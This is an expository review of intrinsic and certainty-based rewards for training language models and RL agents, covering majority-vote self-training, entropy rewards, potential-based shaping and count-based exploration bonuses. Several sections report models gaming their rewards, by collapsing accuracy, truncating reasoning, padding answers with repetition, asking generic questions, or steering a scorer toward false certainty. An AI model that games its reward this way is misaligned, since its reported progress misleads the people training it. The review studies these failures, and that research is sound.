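The theorem is about agreement, but it may also explain why accuracy can rise at first. Suppose a model's most common answer to one question is right, and it gives that answer 40% of the time. On a second question, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 35%. After sharpening, it always gets the first question right and the second wrong, so its average accuracy rises to 50% even though it has received no information about either answer.

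On this account, accuracy should then level off rather than fall much further, because questions with a correct majority would stay correct. But accuracy fell in the larger experiments, so something outside the theorem must be happening in them.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early on, majority-vote training did at least as well as training with the true answers. After that, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, which is a clear case of reward gaming.

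Researchers tuned four training settings for each of five confidence rewards to check whether poor settings had caused the collapse. Performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. Even with all the helpful settings combined, it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

In a more extreme run, the model voted once on each of 1,024 problems and then trained on those fixed votes for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, and accuracy on all three tests dropped to zero.

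The collapse also shows that the first assumption of the theorem fails in large runs. He and colleagues track how often the majority-vote reward matches the reward based on the true answer. In one run with another small model, the match rate fell almost to zero by step 200. The questions with correct majorities at the start would have kept the rate higher if those majorities had not changed. They must have changed, probably because training on one question altered the model's answers to others.

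He and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the early gains to the model learning the correct output format, and the later decline to it losing the unpredictable linking words that help it reason. He and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, because models that started with higher entropy collapsed sooner. Both accounts could be partly right.

He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds, rewarding it for giving its own output a high probability. On 22 problems, the model became more confident, but whether its answer was correct didn't change. Two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct.

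### Short answers and repeated phrases

The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and *self-certainty*, a reward that measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, both declined slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made answers very short. That probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer 0.00003. The model could therefore raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning.

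Averaging entropy over tokens keeps the reward from penalising longer answers. But when He et al. tested two entropy-based rewards that did this, the model began to fill its answers with repeated text. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it can predict the next repetition with great confidence, and each predictable token lowers the average entropy. Suppose a 50-token answer has an average entropy of 1 bit per token. If the model adds 150 tokens of repetition at 0.05 bits each, the average falls to 0.29 bits without any improvement in the answer.

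Repetition is the closest any of these models came to returning to a familiar item, because a model that repeats itself is rewarded for each new copy of a phrase it has just written.

### The same rewards on programming problems

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried four certainty rewards, each an average over tokens, on 6,753 programming problems. Their main model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. For comparison, they also trained it with a reward for passing the problems' test cases.

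They tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The token-entropy reward took accuracy to 16.6% at step 30, while training on test cases took it to 15.4% at step 100. So the certainty reward was briefly ahead. It then levelled off or declined, like the other three, and the model trained for self-certainty was down to 9.3% by step 200. The change in the models' output was much larger:

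| | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Test cases, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy of the answer | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Answers shrank by more than 85% in these runs despite averaging over tokens, which He et al. had suggested would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. Perhaps long reasoning contains many uncertain steps, so cutting it lowers the average uncertainty as well as the total. Self-certainty was one of the slowest rewards to decline in mathematics but did worst in programming, so it is hard to recommend any one certainty reward as the safe choice.

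Stopping early did not help much either. Jin and colleagues took models trained for self-certainty and trained them on test cases for 40 more steps. Models taken from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as training on test cases from the beginning, but those taken from step 105 reached only 12.0%. The damage was less lasting with the token-entropy reward, as a late start still reached 14.8%.

Both teams cite *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025), which identified reward gaming in majority-vote training. According to Jin and colleagues' summary, the gaming occurs when the majority answer is wrong. That fits the sharpening formula, which strengthens a wrong majority as fast as a right one. The programming study extends the concern to rewards that involve no vote. Jin and colleagues did not test voting on programs, because correct programs can look quite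 different, which makes it hard to tell which attempts agree.

### When these rewards are safe to use

Training on fewer problems seems to be safer. He et al. trained models on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. With 128 problems or fewer, the model became confident without collapsing, and with 512 or more it gamed the reward. Runs with three random seeds gave the same result for the smaller sets. The model trained on 32 problems also diverged from the original about half as much as the one trained on 512. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing how it behaves in general.

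This makes the rewards attractive for *test-time training*, in which a model practises on the problems it has to solve. On a set of 40 competition problems, majority-vote training improved accuracy, which then held steady. Jin and colleagues tried something similar with 279 programming problems, which is between the dataset sizes that He and colleagues found safe and unsafe. The model still collapsed at around step 70, though later than with the full training set. The two experiments used different rewards and subjects, so they do not establish a precise limit on the number of problems that is safe.

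Training on a small set of problems can improve accuracy even when the model's majority answers are wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always incorrect. Training made the model more confident in those wrong answers, yet its accuracy rose on two other sets of problems. The wrong answers themselves cannot have taught it this, but becoming more confident in its favoured answers may have helped on other problems, where those answers were right.

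Whether and when training collapses also depends on the starting model. In the experiments of He and colleagues, one small model that had already trained on worked examples of reasoning kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout, while a related model without that training collapsed by step 200. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family failed by step 40. The first model did not collapse during the experiment, although He and colleagues call collapse inevitable. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose a short run on the majority-vote reward as a quick test of which model to train.

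Rewarding certainty depends on confidence being a good guide to correctness. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that, before reinforcement learning, one mathematics model generally gave correct answers a higher probability than incorrect ones. Training on true answers raised the probability of both and narrowed the gap. Adding a reward for low entropy, or greater certainty, narrowed the gap further and so made confidence a worse guide to correctness. Adding a reward for high entropy had the opposite effect.

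The same team also kept a model's entropy close to its starting level throughout training. That model ended up more accurate on a set of competition problems than one whose entropy collapsed, so a model can become more accurate without becoming more certain.

Training worked better when He and colleagues had the model check its own work. They used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. The model's judgement of its own solutions set the reward. Around step 200 the reward became less accurate as the model exploited its own checking, but the accuracy then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising. Two models trained this way did better than the same models trained to be confident.

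### Models that choose their own questions

In these language-model experiments, the researchers chose the questions. A model could make its answers more predictable, but it could not skip a hard question for an easy one, so the experiments do not test the learner in the earlier examples, which chooses its own items. The surprise-minimising agents of Berseth and colleagues could choose which states to seek out, but their worlds kept changing. Dialogue agents also have some choice, since they can steer a conversation. The prediction that a learner choosing its own items will settle on common ones therefore rests mainly on the calculations in the previous sections. The repeated phrases are the closest observed parallel.

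Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that models that generate their own training risk repeatedly meeting familiar situations, which would limit the value of even a reward that takes little compute to calculate.

Some designers of such systems have avoided using a certainty reward to choose questions. In R-Zero (He et al.), one model writes questions and another answers them. The question-writer gets the most reward when the other model is about 50% confident, and it loses reward for repeating itself. The answering model still trains on its own majority votes, but the question-writer gets little reward for a question that the other model already answers the same way every time.

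## Does rewarding the reduction of uncertainty, rather than certainty itself, stop the gaming?

Rewarding the reduction of uncertainty stops some of the gaming. An agent rewarded this way earns nothing more for what it already knows, as long as it also loses reward when its certainty falls. But it can still earn reward by becoming confident of something false, so several recent designs for conversational agents also compare the agent's belief with the true answer. Neither change ensures that the agent explores well.

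### Why shaping rewards cancel out

Potential-based shaping is the standard way to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, which is a score for every state, and adds this amount to the reward at each step:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policies with this addition are also the best policies without it, whatever the potential. The reason is that, after discounting, the additions cancel along any path, just as the gains and losses of certainty did earlier. This leaves

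$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

On a long path, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The proof also shows that if an added reward for moving between states lacks this form, it can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that lacked this form.

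The theorem can be applied to uncertainty by setting the potential to $-H_t$, where $H_t$ is the total entropy of the agent's beliefs. The added reward is then $H_t - \gamma H_{t+1}$, which is the uncertainty-reduction reward with $H_{t+1}$ discounted. The state must now include the agent's beliefs. In 2013, Eck and colleagues extended the theorem to agents that cannot observe the full state and so plan with beliefs.

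For example, a learner with $\gamma = 0.99$ might start with 1 bit of uncertainty about one unknown item. Learning the item leaves 0.47 bits and earns 0.54, and then forgetting it earns −0.52. After discounting, the total is 0.02. Doing nothing for two turns also earns 0.02, so the learner gains no advantage by learning and forgetting the item.

### The full guarantee removes the reward for learning

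The learner gains nothing by remembering the item either. If it never looks, it earns 0.01 a turn, for a discounted total of 1 over an endless run. If it learns the item at once and keeps it, it earns 0.54 on the first turn and about 0.005 on every later turn, which also adds up to 1 after discounting. When the shaped reward is the only reward, all policies are equally good and the agent has no reason to learn anything. An agent can't game potential-based shaping because the shaping never changes which policies are best. It is meant to help an agent with a task that already has a reward.

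A designer who wants knowledge for its own sake can leave the discount out of the reward and use $H_t - H_{t+1}$. Over an endless run, the total discounted reward is then the starting entropy minus a weighted average of the entropy afterwards, as in the rearrangement by Viteri and colleagues. Learning therefore raises the total, and learning sooner raises it more.

In an endless run, a certainty reward of $-H_{t+1}$ would rank the policies the same way, because $H$ here covers everything the agent could learn. In the earlier example of the old and new questions, the certainty reward favoured the old question because it scored only the question the agent chose. A designer can remove that preference by subtracting what the agent already knew about the chosen question, or by scoring all the questions on every turn.

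Rewarding the change in certainty, rather than certainty itself, matters more when the agent can decide how long to continue. An agent that gets 0.9 per turn for being 90% sure gets twice as much over twenty turns as over ten. If it is rewarded for the change instead, it gets nothing more once it stops learning.

### When the cancellation fails

The terms cancel only if the agent loses at each step exactly the amount it gained at the previous one. Suppose a program scores a state at 0.9, and the designer then retrains the program so that it scores the same state at 0.7. The agent gained 0.9 when it reached the state but loses only 0.7 when it moves on, so it keeps 0.2. Clipping the reward at zero has a similar effect, as in the earlier example of relearning.

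Designers also usually set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Otherwise, if the episode stops after a few steps, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ may still be large, and the agent might do best by finishing in a high-potential state instead of doing its task.

With $\Phi = -H$, this remedy gives the agent a final reward equal to its remaining uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, an agent that starts a conversation with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with 0.47 receives 0.53 along the way and 0.47 at the end. If it learns nothing, it receives 0 along the way and 1 at the end, so the total is the same. A designer who wants the agent to finish a conversation knowing more than it did at the start has to leave out the final reward, and so gives up the guarantee.

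### Teaching a simulated student

Wan and colleagues compared rewards for certainty with rewards for changes in certainty. They used the teacher model described earlier, whose reward depends on a second model's estimate of the student's preferred style. Some versions of the reward used the current estimate at each turn, and others used how much the estimate had improved since the turn before. The teacher also received the task reward at the end of the conversation.

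One version rewarded the teacher on every turn for the probability that the second model assigned to the student's true type. With this reward, the conversations got longer. We would expect this, because once the second model has identified the student, each extra turn earns the same high reward again.

A differenced version rewarded the increase in the logarithm of that probability. It beat the per-turn version on conversation quality in 81% of comparisons. However, the per-turn version did not use a logarithm, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from rewarding changes.

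Wan and colleagues also trained a health adviser that had to question a user before recommending an exercise strategy. It received the task reward only if the strategy suited that user. Training on the task reward alone raised its success rate from 54% to 68.5%, and adding a reward for learning about the user raised it further. The adviser needs this information to succeed, so there is little conflict between the two rewards in this task.

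### Confident but wrong

Rewarding reductions in entropy does not by itself prevent the "controlling behavior" that Wan and colleagues saw, in which the teacher seemed to steer the second model towards one type of student. Moving the estimate of the student's type from 50/50 to 90/10 lowers its entropy by 0.53 bits, even if it now favours the wrong type. The teacher would still get a reward for this false certainty, but only once instead of on every turn.

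A *grounded reward* checks the belief against the truth. Suppose half the students prefer stories and half prefer hands-on work. One teacher steers the estimate to 90/10 in favour of hands-on work for every student. Another asks a useful question, after which the estimate is 90/10 in favour of the student's true type nine times in ten and wrong the tenth time. Their average rewards are:

| What the reward measures | Steering every student | Asking a useful question |
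|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Rise in the probability of the true type | 0 | 0.32 |
| Rise in the logarithm (base 2) of that probability | −0.74 | 0.53 |

The entropy reward is the same for both teachers. Under the logarithmic reward, a teacher who asks still receives a reward equal to the fall in entropy, but one who steers loses reward because confident mistakes are heavily penalised. The steering teacher loses 2.32 bits for each student it misrepresents and gains only 0.85 bits for each student who happens to fit.

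The logarithm matters more when one type is more common. If 60% of students prefer hands-on work, an honest scorer that knows nothing else stays at 60/40 and gives the true type an average probability of 0.52. A teacher that steers every estimate to 90/10 in favour of hands-on work raises this average to 0.58, so a reward for plain probability still favours treating everyone as a typical student. The same steering lowers the logarithmic score by an average of 0.45 bits per student.

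Grounding requires someone to know each student's true type during training. Designers know the types of simulated students because they assign them, but they don't have this information for real students. Grounding also assumes that the teacher cannot change the student's type. A real student might come to prefer whatever the teacher keeps offering, so a teacher rewarded for predicting the student's current preference could gain by shaping it.

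### Agents that ask users questions

Since then, several teams have used similar rewards to train agents to ask for missing information. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to add questions to simulated customer-service conversations. The model's reward is the average rise per token in the log-probability it assigns to the customer's true goal after the customer replies, or zero if it asks nothing.

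They also trained a version rewarded for the final log-probability alone, without subtracting the earlier one. This is a grounded certainty reward, so the comparison appears to directly test certainty against its increase. The model rewarded for the increase asked 1.3 questions per task, and the main agent completed 17.8% of its tasks. The model rewarded for certainty asked 2.4 questions per task, and the agent completed 12.8%. Without any added questions, the agent completed 15.4%.

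But the subtraction may not explain the difference. During training, the model samples several questions for the same conversation, and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average. The earlier log-probability is identical for every question in the group, so subtracting it shifts all the scores equally and leaves each question as far above or below the average as before. The two rewards should therefore train the model in the same way, according to the published formulas. The difference probably has another cause, such as chance or how each version scored silence. The largest difference, on a set of 50 airline tasks, was fewer than four tasks.

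Rewarding the increase did train a useful model, which raised the average success rate across five different main agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. This improvement depended partly on the simulated customer, though. Deng and colleagues found that if the customer revealed the goal in reply to any question, the model tended to game the reward by asking generic questions. They therefore used a stricter customer that gave information only when the question was specific and relevant.

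### Checking for generic questions

In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward each question according to how the user's reply affects the probability of the agent's next action. They calculate the probability the agent assigns to that action with the reply, and again with the reply replaced by the text "No information found." The reward is the average difference in log-probability over the action's tokens, and it does not refer to the true answer.

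This discourages repeated questions, because the method hides only the latest reply. If the user has already given a travel date, asking for it again should barely change the next action. But the reward measures whether a reply affects what the agent does, not whether the effect is helpful.

Kong and colleagues prove that an agent needs some of this information to succeed. For instance, if the user has one of eight equally likely goals, an agent that identifies the right one 90% of the time must have gained at least 2.25 bits in total. But gaining 2.25 bits doesn't guarantee success, because they could be about things unrelated to the goal.

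An agent might therefore ask "Could you tell me more?" and earn a large reward because the long answer changes its next action. To check for this, Kong and colleagues labelled questions after training as *targeted* if they asked for a specific detail that the task needs, such as an order number, and *generic* otherwise. They then compared how often each type occurred among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward.

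They made the same comparison for an agent trained without their *variance gate*, which controls the weight of the information reward. Their method makes several attempts at each task. If all the attempts do equally well, the task reward gives no guidance, and the gate gives the information reward its greatest weight. The gate lowers that weight as the results differ more.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
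|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions in the top 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions in the top 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average information reward, generic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more on average than targeted ones, and conversations became longer. Among responses of similar length, targeted questions still earned 0.06 less than generic ones without the gate, but 0.32 more with it. An information reward can therefore be gamed even though it gives little for repetition.

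The gate may not be what prevents this. Its value never exceeds one half, so removing it may have increased the overall weight of the information reward as well as changing when that weight applied. Kong and colleagues separately found that performance fell sharply when they set the weight to 2.0 rather than between 0.1 and 0.5.

Training on the information reward alone worked much less well than the full method. One model's average score across all the tests fell slightly, from 0.326 to 0.319, with the information reward alone, but rose to 0.481 with the full method. A second model's average rose from 0.267 to 0.312 with the information reward alone, and to 0.455 with the full method. Gaining information was useful mainly when a task reward determined which information mattered.

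### A scorer that training cannot change

In the designs of Deng and Kong and their colleagues, the model that asks the questions also calculates the reward, so training changes the scorer too. The model can therefore also earn more reward by getting worse at guessing the answer without the reply, which increases the reply's measured effect. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 before the reply and 0.9 afterwards, for a gain of 0.85 bits. If training lowered the first probability to 0.25, the gain would rise to 1.85 bits, even though the model ended up equally sure of the answer.

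Deng and colleagues checked for something like this by tracking both probabilities. The probability without the reply fluctuated a little, while the probability with the reply rose further above it. Their model's reward therefore seems to have grown because the model asked better questions.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a frozen scorer so that training cannot alter it. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions, some of them ambiguous, about financial tables and other texts. If a user asks for an amount without giving a year, and the table lists two years, the model should ask which one. A copy of the model that no longer learns calculates the log-probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, which ties the reward to the correct answer.

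To test whether freezing matters, Li and colleagues trained another version in which the current model calculated the score. They graded answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With the frozen scorer, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and reached an F1 of 0.795. With the changing scorer, it asked on 23.3% and reached 0.607. When it did ask, its answers afterwards scored 0.359, compared with 0.768 with the frozen scorer.

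These results favour the frozen scorer, but they are not evidence that the other model gamed its reward. A model that exploited its scorer should earn a rising reward while its answers get worse. With the changing scorer, the average reward rose only from 0.47 early in training to 0.53 late on, compared with a rise from 0.62 to 0.78 with the frozen scorer. The changing scorer seems to have guided training poorly. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

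A frozen scorer can't be used to train a model on when to ask, because a conversation without a question has no reply to score. Li and colleagues therefore added a separate reward. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Without this separate reward, it asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous questions. Without the information reward, it still asked about 76.3% of them, but its subsequent answers scored lower (0.700 compared with 0.768), which suggests that the information reward mainly improved what the model asked.

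CIGAsk does not meet the conditions of the shaping theorem, even though its scorer is fixed, because it limits each information reward to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). A misleading reply that lowers the probability of the right answer from 50% to 10% should reduce the total reward by 1.61 nats but reduces it by only 0.5. A second reply that restores the probability then adds the full 1.61, for a net gain of 1.11. A model that could arrange such pairs of replies would increase its reward by creating confusion and clearing it up. But it has little opportunity to do this, because it can ask at most three times and the simulated user normally tells the truth.

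That user also has instructions to challenge vague questions, so CIGAsk's resistance to generic questions may depend partly on the simulation. Comparing a belief with the true answer also helps little if the replies that inform the belief are wrong. When Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user instead, F1 fell to 0.677. In a check of eight conversations, that model had answered in line with the user's real intention only once. A 7-billion-parameter model did so all eight times, and F1 was 0.783.

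### Shaping other intrinsic rewards

Most intrinsic rewards are not differences in a potential. A bonus for a surprising observation, for example, depends on what the agent has seen before. Forbes and colleagues developed ways to convert such rewards so that they leave the best policies unchanged. These include Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation and Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), both from 2024, and a 2025 extension for rewards that depend on actions. GRM matches each bonus with a later deduction of the same discounted value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it could follow a bonus of 0.50 with a deduction of 0.55 ten steps later.

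In 2022, Chen and colleagues took a different approach, using constrained optimisation to adjust the weight of the intrinsic reward automatically while leaving the reward itself unchanged. The weight rises when the agent needs to explore and falls when it does not.

*Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) measured how intrinsic rewards change agents' behaviour, with and without GRM. The agents moved around small grid worlds, opening doors and looking for a goal. One intrinsic reward was higher for rarely visited states, another for less predictable choices of action, and the third for larger prediction errors. These rewards favour novelty or variety over certainty, so the study tests the conversion method, not the habit of returning to familiar items.

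On four maps, the researchers compared each agent with one that had no intrinsic reward. They recorded the share of time each agent spent on each square and added up the differences, giving a score from 0 (identical patterns) to 2 (no overlap). A score of 0.4 means one agent would have to spend 20% of its time on different squares to match the other.

GRM did not consistently bring agents closer to the comparison agent. Across twelve combinations of map and intrinsic reward, it lowered the difference from the comparison agent in five and raised it in seven. The average difference was about 0.59 without GRM and 0.60 with it. On the map with two coloured doors, GRM reduced the difference for the action-variety reward from 0.99 to 0.55. On an empty map, it increased the difference for the visit reward from 0.42 to 0.79.

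This does not contradict the theory. GRM guarantees that the best policies remain best, but these agents may not have reached one when training stopped. On the map with two coloured doors, the comparison agent itself failed to learn a good policy in two of its ten training runs, while the agents with the prediction-error reward or the unconverted visit reward succeeded in all ten. A large difference from the comparison agent could therefore be an improvement, and some of it is probably ordinary variation between runs.

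### A harmless reward can still explore badly

Even if a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, the agent still has to find that policy, and shaping may offer only limited help. Many agents keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is an estimate of the total reward that will follow. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that giving such an agent potential-based rewards produces the same updates as adding the potential to its initial Q-values and leaving the rewards unchanged. Shaping therefore acts like a first guess, which experience gradually corrects.

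The guess can speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good it is. If the potential is how familiar the current room is, the agent will at first tend to move towards familiar rooms. The best policy is still to go to the goal, wherever it is, but an agent with limited training might never visit the room that contains it.

The grid worlds show the same gap between the guarantee and agents' performance. On the smaller of two maps with a locked door, agents with GRM took longer to reach the maximum reward than agents given the same intrinsic rewards without conversion. On a four-room map, the agent with the converted visit reward was much less successful at finding the goal than the agent with the original reward. In a test on one layout, it spent its time in the three rooms without the goal.

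On the larger locked-door map, the agent never learned the task without an intrinsic reward. It succeeded in four of ten runs with the original visit reward and in six of ten with the GRM version. It failed in every run with the other two intrinsic rewards, with or without GRM, although GRM gave them the same guarantee.

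## How do visit counts and exploration bonuses push an agent towards new items?

An exploration bonus is an added reward for choices that the agent has seldom made, and it shrinks as the agent repeats them. When added to a certainty reward, the bonus can make new items more attractive than familiar ones. This effect usually lasts only a while, because the certainty reward does not shrink.

### Why the bonus falls with the square root of the count

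A gambler wants to find the slot machine with the highest average payout, where each play pays between 0 and 1. After $n$ plays of a machine, the gambler estimates its true average from the average payout so far. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so the variance of this estimate is $1/n$ times the variance of a single play. The typical error is the square root of that variance, so it falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and quadrupling the number of plays halves the error.

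*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) describes a method in which the gambler works out a range for each machine that very probably contains its true average, then plays the machine whose range has the highest upper end. At 95% confidence, the range extends $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$ either side of the observed average after $n$ plays. Suppose machine A has averaged 0.6 over 100 plays and machine B 0.5 over 10. The upper end is 0.74 for A and 0.93 for B, so the gambler plays B. If B keeps averaging 0.5, its upper end falls below A's once B has been played 34 times in total, and the gambler goes back to A.

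This approach is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The gambler treats each option as if it were as good as the evidence allows, and by playing it either gets an option that really is that good or soon learns that it isn't.

For an agent that moves between states, Strehl and Littman add a bonus to the estimated value of each action $a$ in each state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}} .$$

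Here $\hat R$ is the average reward so far, $\hat T$ gives the observed frequencies of the next states, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The value of a state includes the bonuses the agent can reach from it, so the agent will plan a route to a rarely tried action several steps away.

Strehl and Littman prove that, if $\beta$ is large enough, these estimates very probably never fall below the true best values. The agent then acts within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that number is at most $|S|^2|A| / (\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. This is a worst-case bound, and with 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it comes to 40 trillion steps. The guarantee also covers only the task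 reward, so the agent may leave a place unexplored if going there isn't worthwhile even by an optimistic estimate.

### Counting when nothing repeats exactly

A table of counts is of little use in a video game, where two frames nearly always differ by a few pixels and almost every count is 0 or 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) instead derives a count from a *density model*, a program that gives each possible frame a probability based on the frames seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a frame before the agent sees it, and $\rho'$ its probability after the model has trained on that one sighting.

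If the model were simply keeping a tally, with $N$ sightings of the frame among $n$ frames, the two probabilities would be

$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}.$$

The first equation gives $n = N/\rho$. Substituting this into the second and solving for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If one more sighting of a frame raises the model's probability for it from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is $0.10 \times 0.89 / 0.01 = 8.9$ and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{8.9} = 0.34\beta$. If the probability rises only to 0.101, the pseudo-count is 89.9 and the bonus is $0.11\beta$. A small rise means that the model had little left to learn about the frame. Even a frame that the agent has never seen can have a substantial pseudo-count if it resembles frames the agent has seen.

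Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, using a scripted player that alternated between long periods of waiting and crossing. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side began near zero and rose with the number of crossings. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, so the two were ranked correctly by familiarity. But both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts (1,285 for the far side and about 140,000 for the start), and the ratio between them was also wrong.

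Bellemare and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the model, the information gain from one sighting is at most $1/N$. After 100 sightings that is at most a hundredth, although the typical error in an average is still a tenth of what it was after one. An agent with a bonus this small could abandon a good option after some early bad luck. Kolter and Ng had proved in 2009 that no bonus of at most $\beta/N$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Agents that plan for all their future information gains avoid this problem, which affects those that consider only the next gain.

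### Hashing, random networks and coin flips

Density models are awkward to use for counting because they must produce proper probabilities, never lower a frame's probability after training on it, and train exactly once on each visit. Several later methods do not have these requirements.

In *#Exploration* (2016), Tang, Houthooft and colleagues group similar states and count visits to each group. Their simplest version represents each state as a list of numbers and compares it with $k$ random directions, chosen once at the start. For each direction, the program records a plus or a minus, depending on which side the state falls. This string of $k$ signs is the state's *hash code*. The program counts how often each code has occurred, and the bonus is $\beta$ divided by the square root of that count.

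The bonus therefore approximates one based on visits to a neighbourhood of similar states, and $k$ determines the size of the neighbourhood. If the angle between two states is 9 degrees, each sign has a 5% chance of differing. The states then have a 66% chance of sharing an 8-sign code, but only a 19% chance of sharing a 32-sign code. A recent method, *SUN* (2026), counts neighbours directly. It records how many other stored states lie within a fixed distance of each stored state, and adds one to the neighbours' counts whenever it stores a new state.

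*Random network distillation* gives a novelty bonus without counting visits. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network with random weights that never change, which turns each frame into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network trains to reproduce those numbers on the frames the agent meets, and its squared error is the bonus. The error roughly measures how little the second network has trained on similar frames. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained the second network on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit. The error need not fall as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with repeated visits, because how quickly it falls depends on the details of training.

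Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, recover that rate with random numbers. Each time the agent meets a state, the program flips a coin, scores it as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the score from the state. The flips are unpredictable, so the network's best output is the average of all the flips for that state. After one visit, the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After three visits, the average is ±1 a quarter of the time and ±1/3 otherwise, so the expected square is

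$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac19 = \tfrac13 .$$

After $n$ visits, the expected square of the average coin flip is $1/n$, so the program can estimate the number of visits from the square. The square root approximates the count bonus. A single coin gives a noisy estimate, so the program flips several per visit and averages the squares. The trained network tends to output a value near zero for an unfamiliar state, which would wrongly indicate a huge count. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a fixed random network, so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1.

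The comparison used a small grid world where the true visit counts were known but the agent saw only images. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip bonuses were close to the true values. A density model gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times. Bonuses from random network distillation followed roughly the right trend but were more scattered, and they fell too fast for states with high counts.

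*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) and *Count Counts* (2025) have since applied coin-flip counting to language models. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses low counts to discourage unfamiliar actions in agents that learn only from recorded data, because these agents cannot try such actions to see what happens.

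### Early results on Atari games

Before 2016, most published agents scored close to zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Using pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent consistently got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points by 100 million. They also added the bonus to a different learning algorithm and tested it on 60 Atari games. The bonus reduced the number of games on which the algorithm failed to do much better than random play from 15 to 10.

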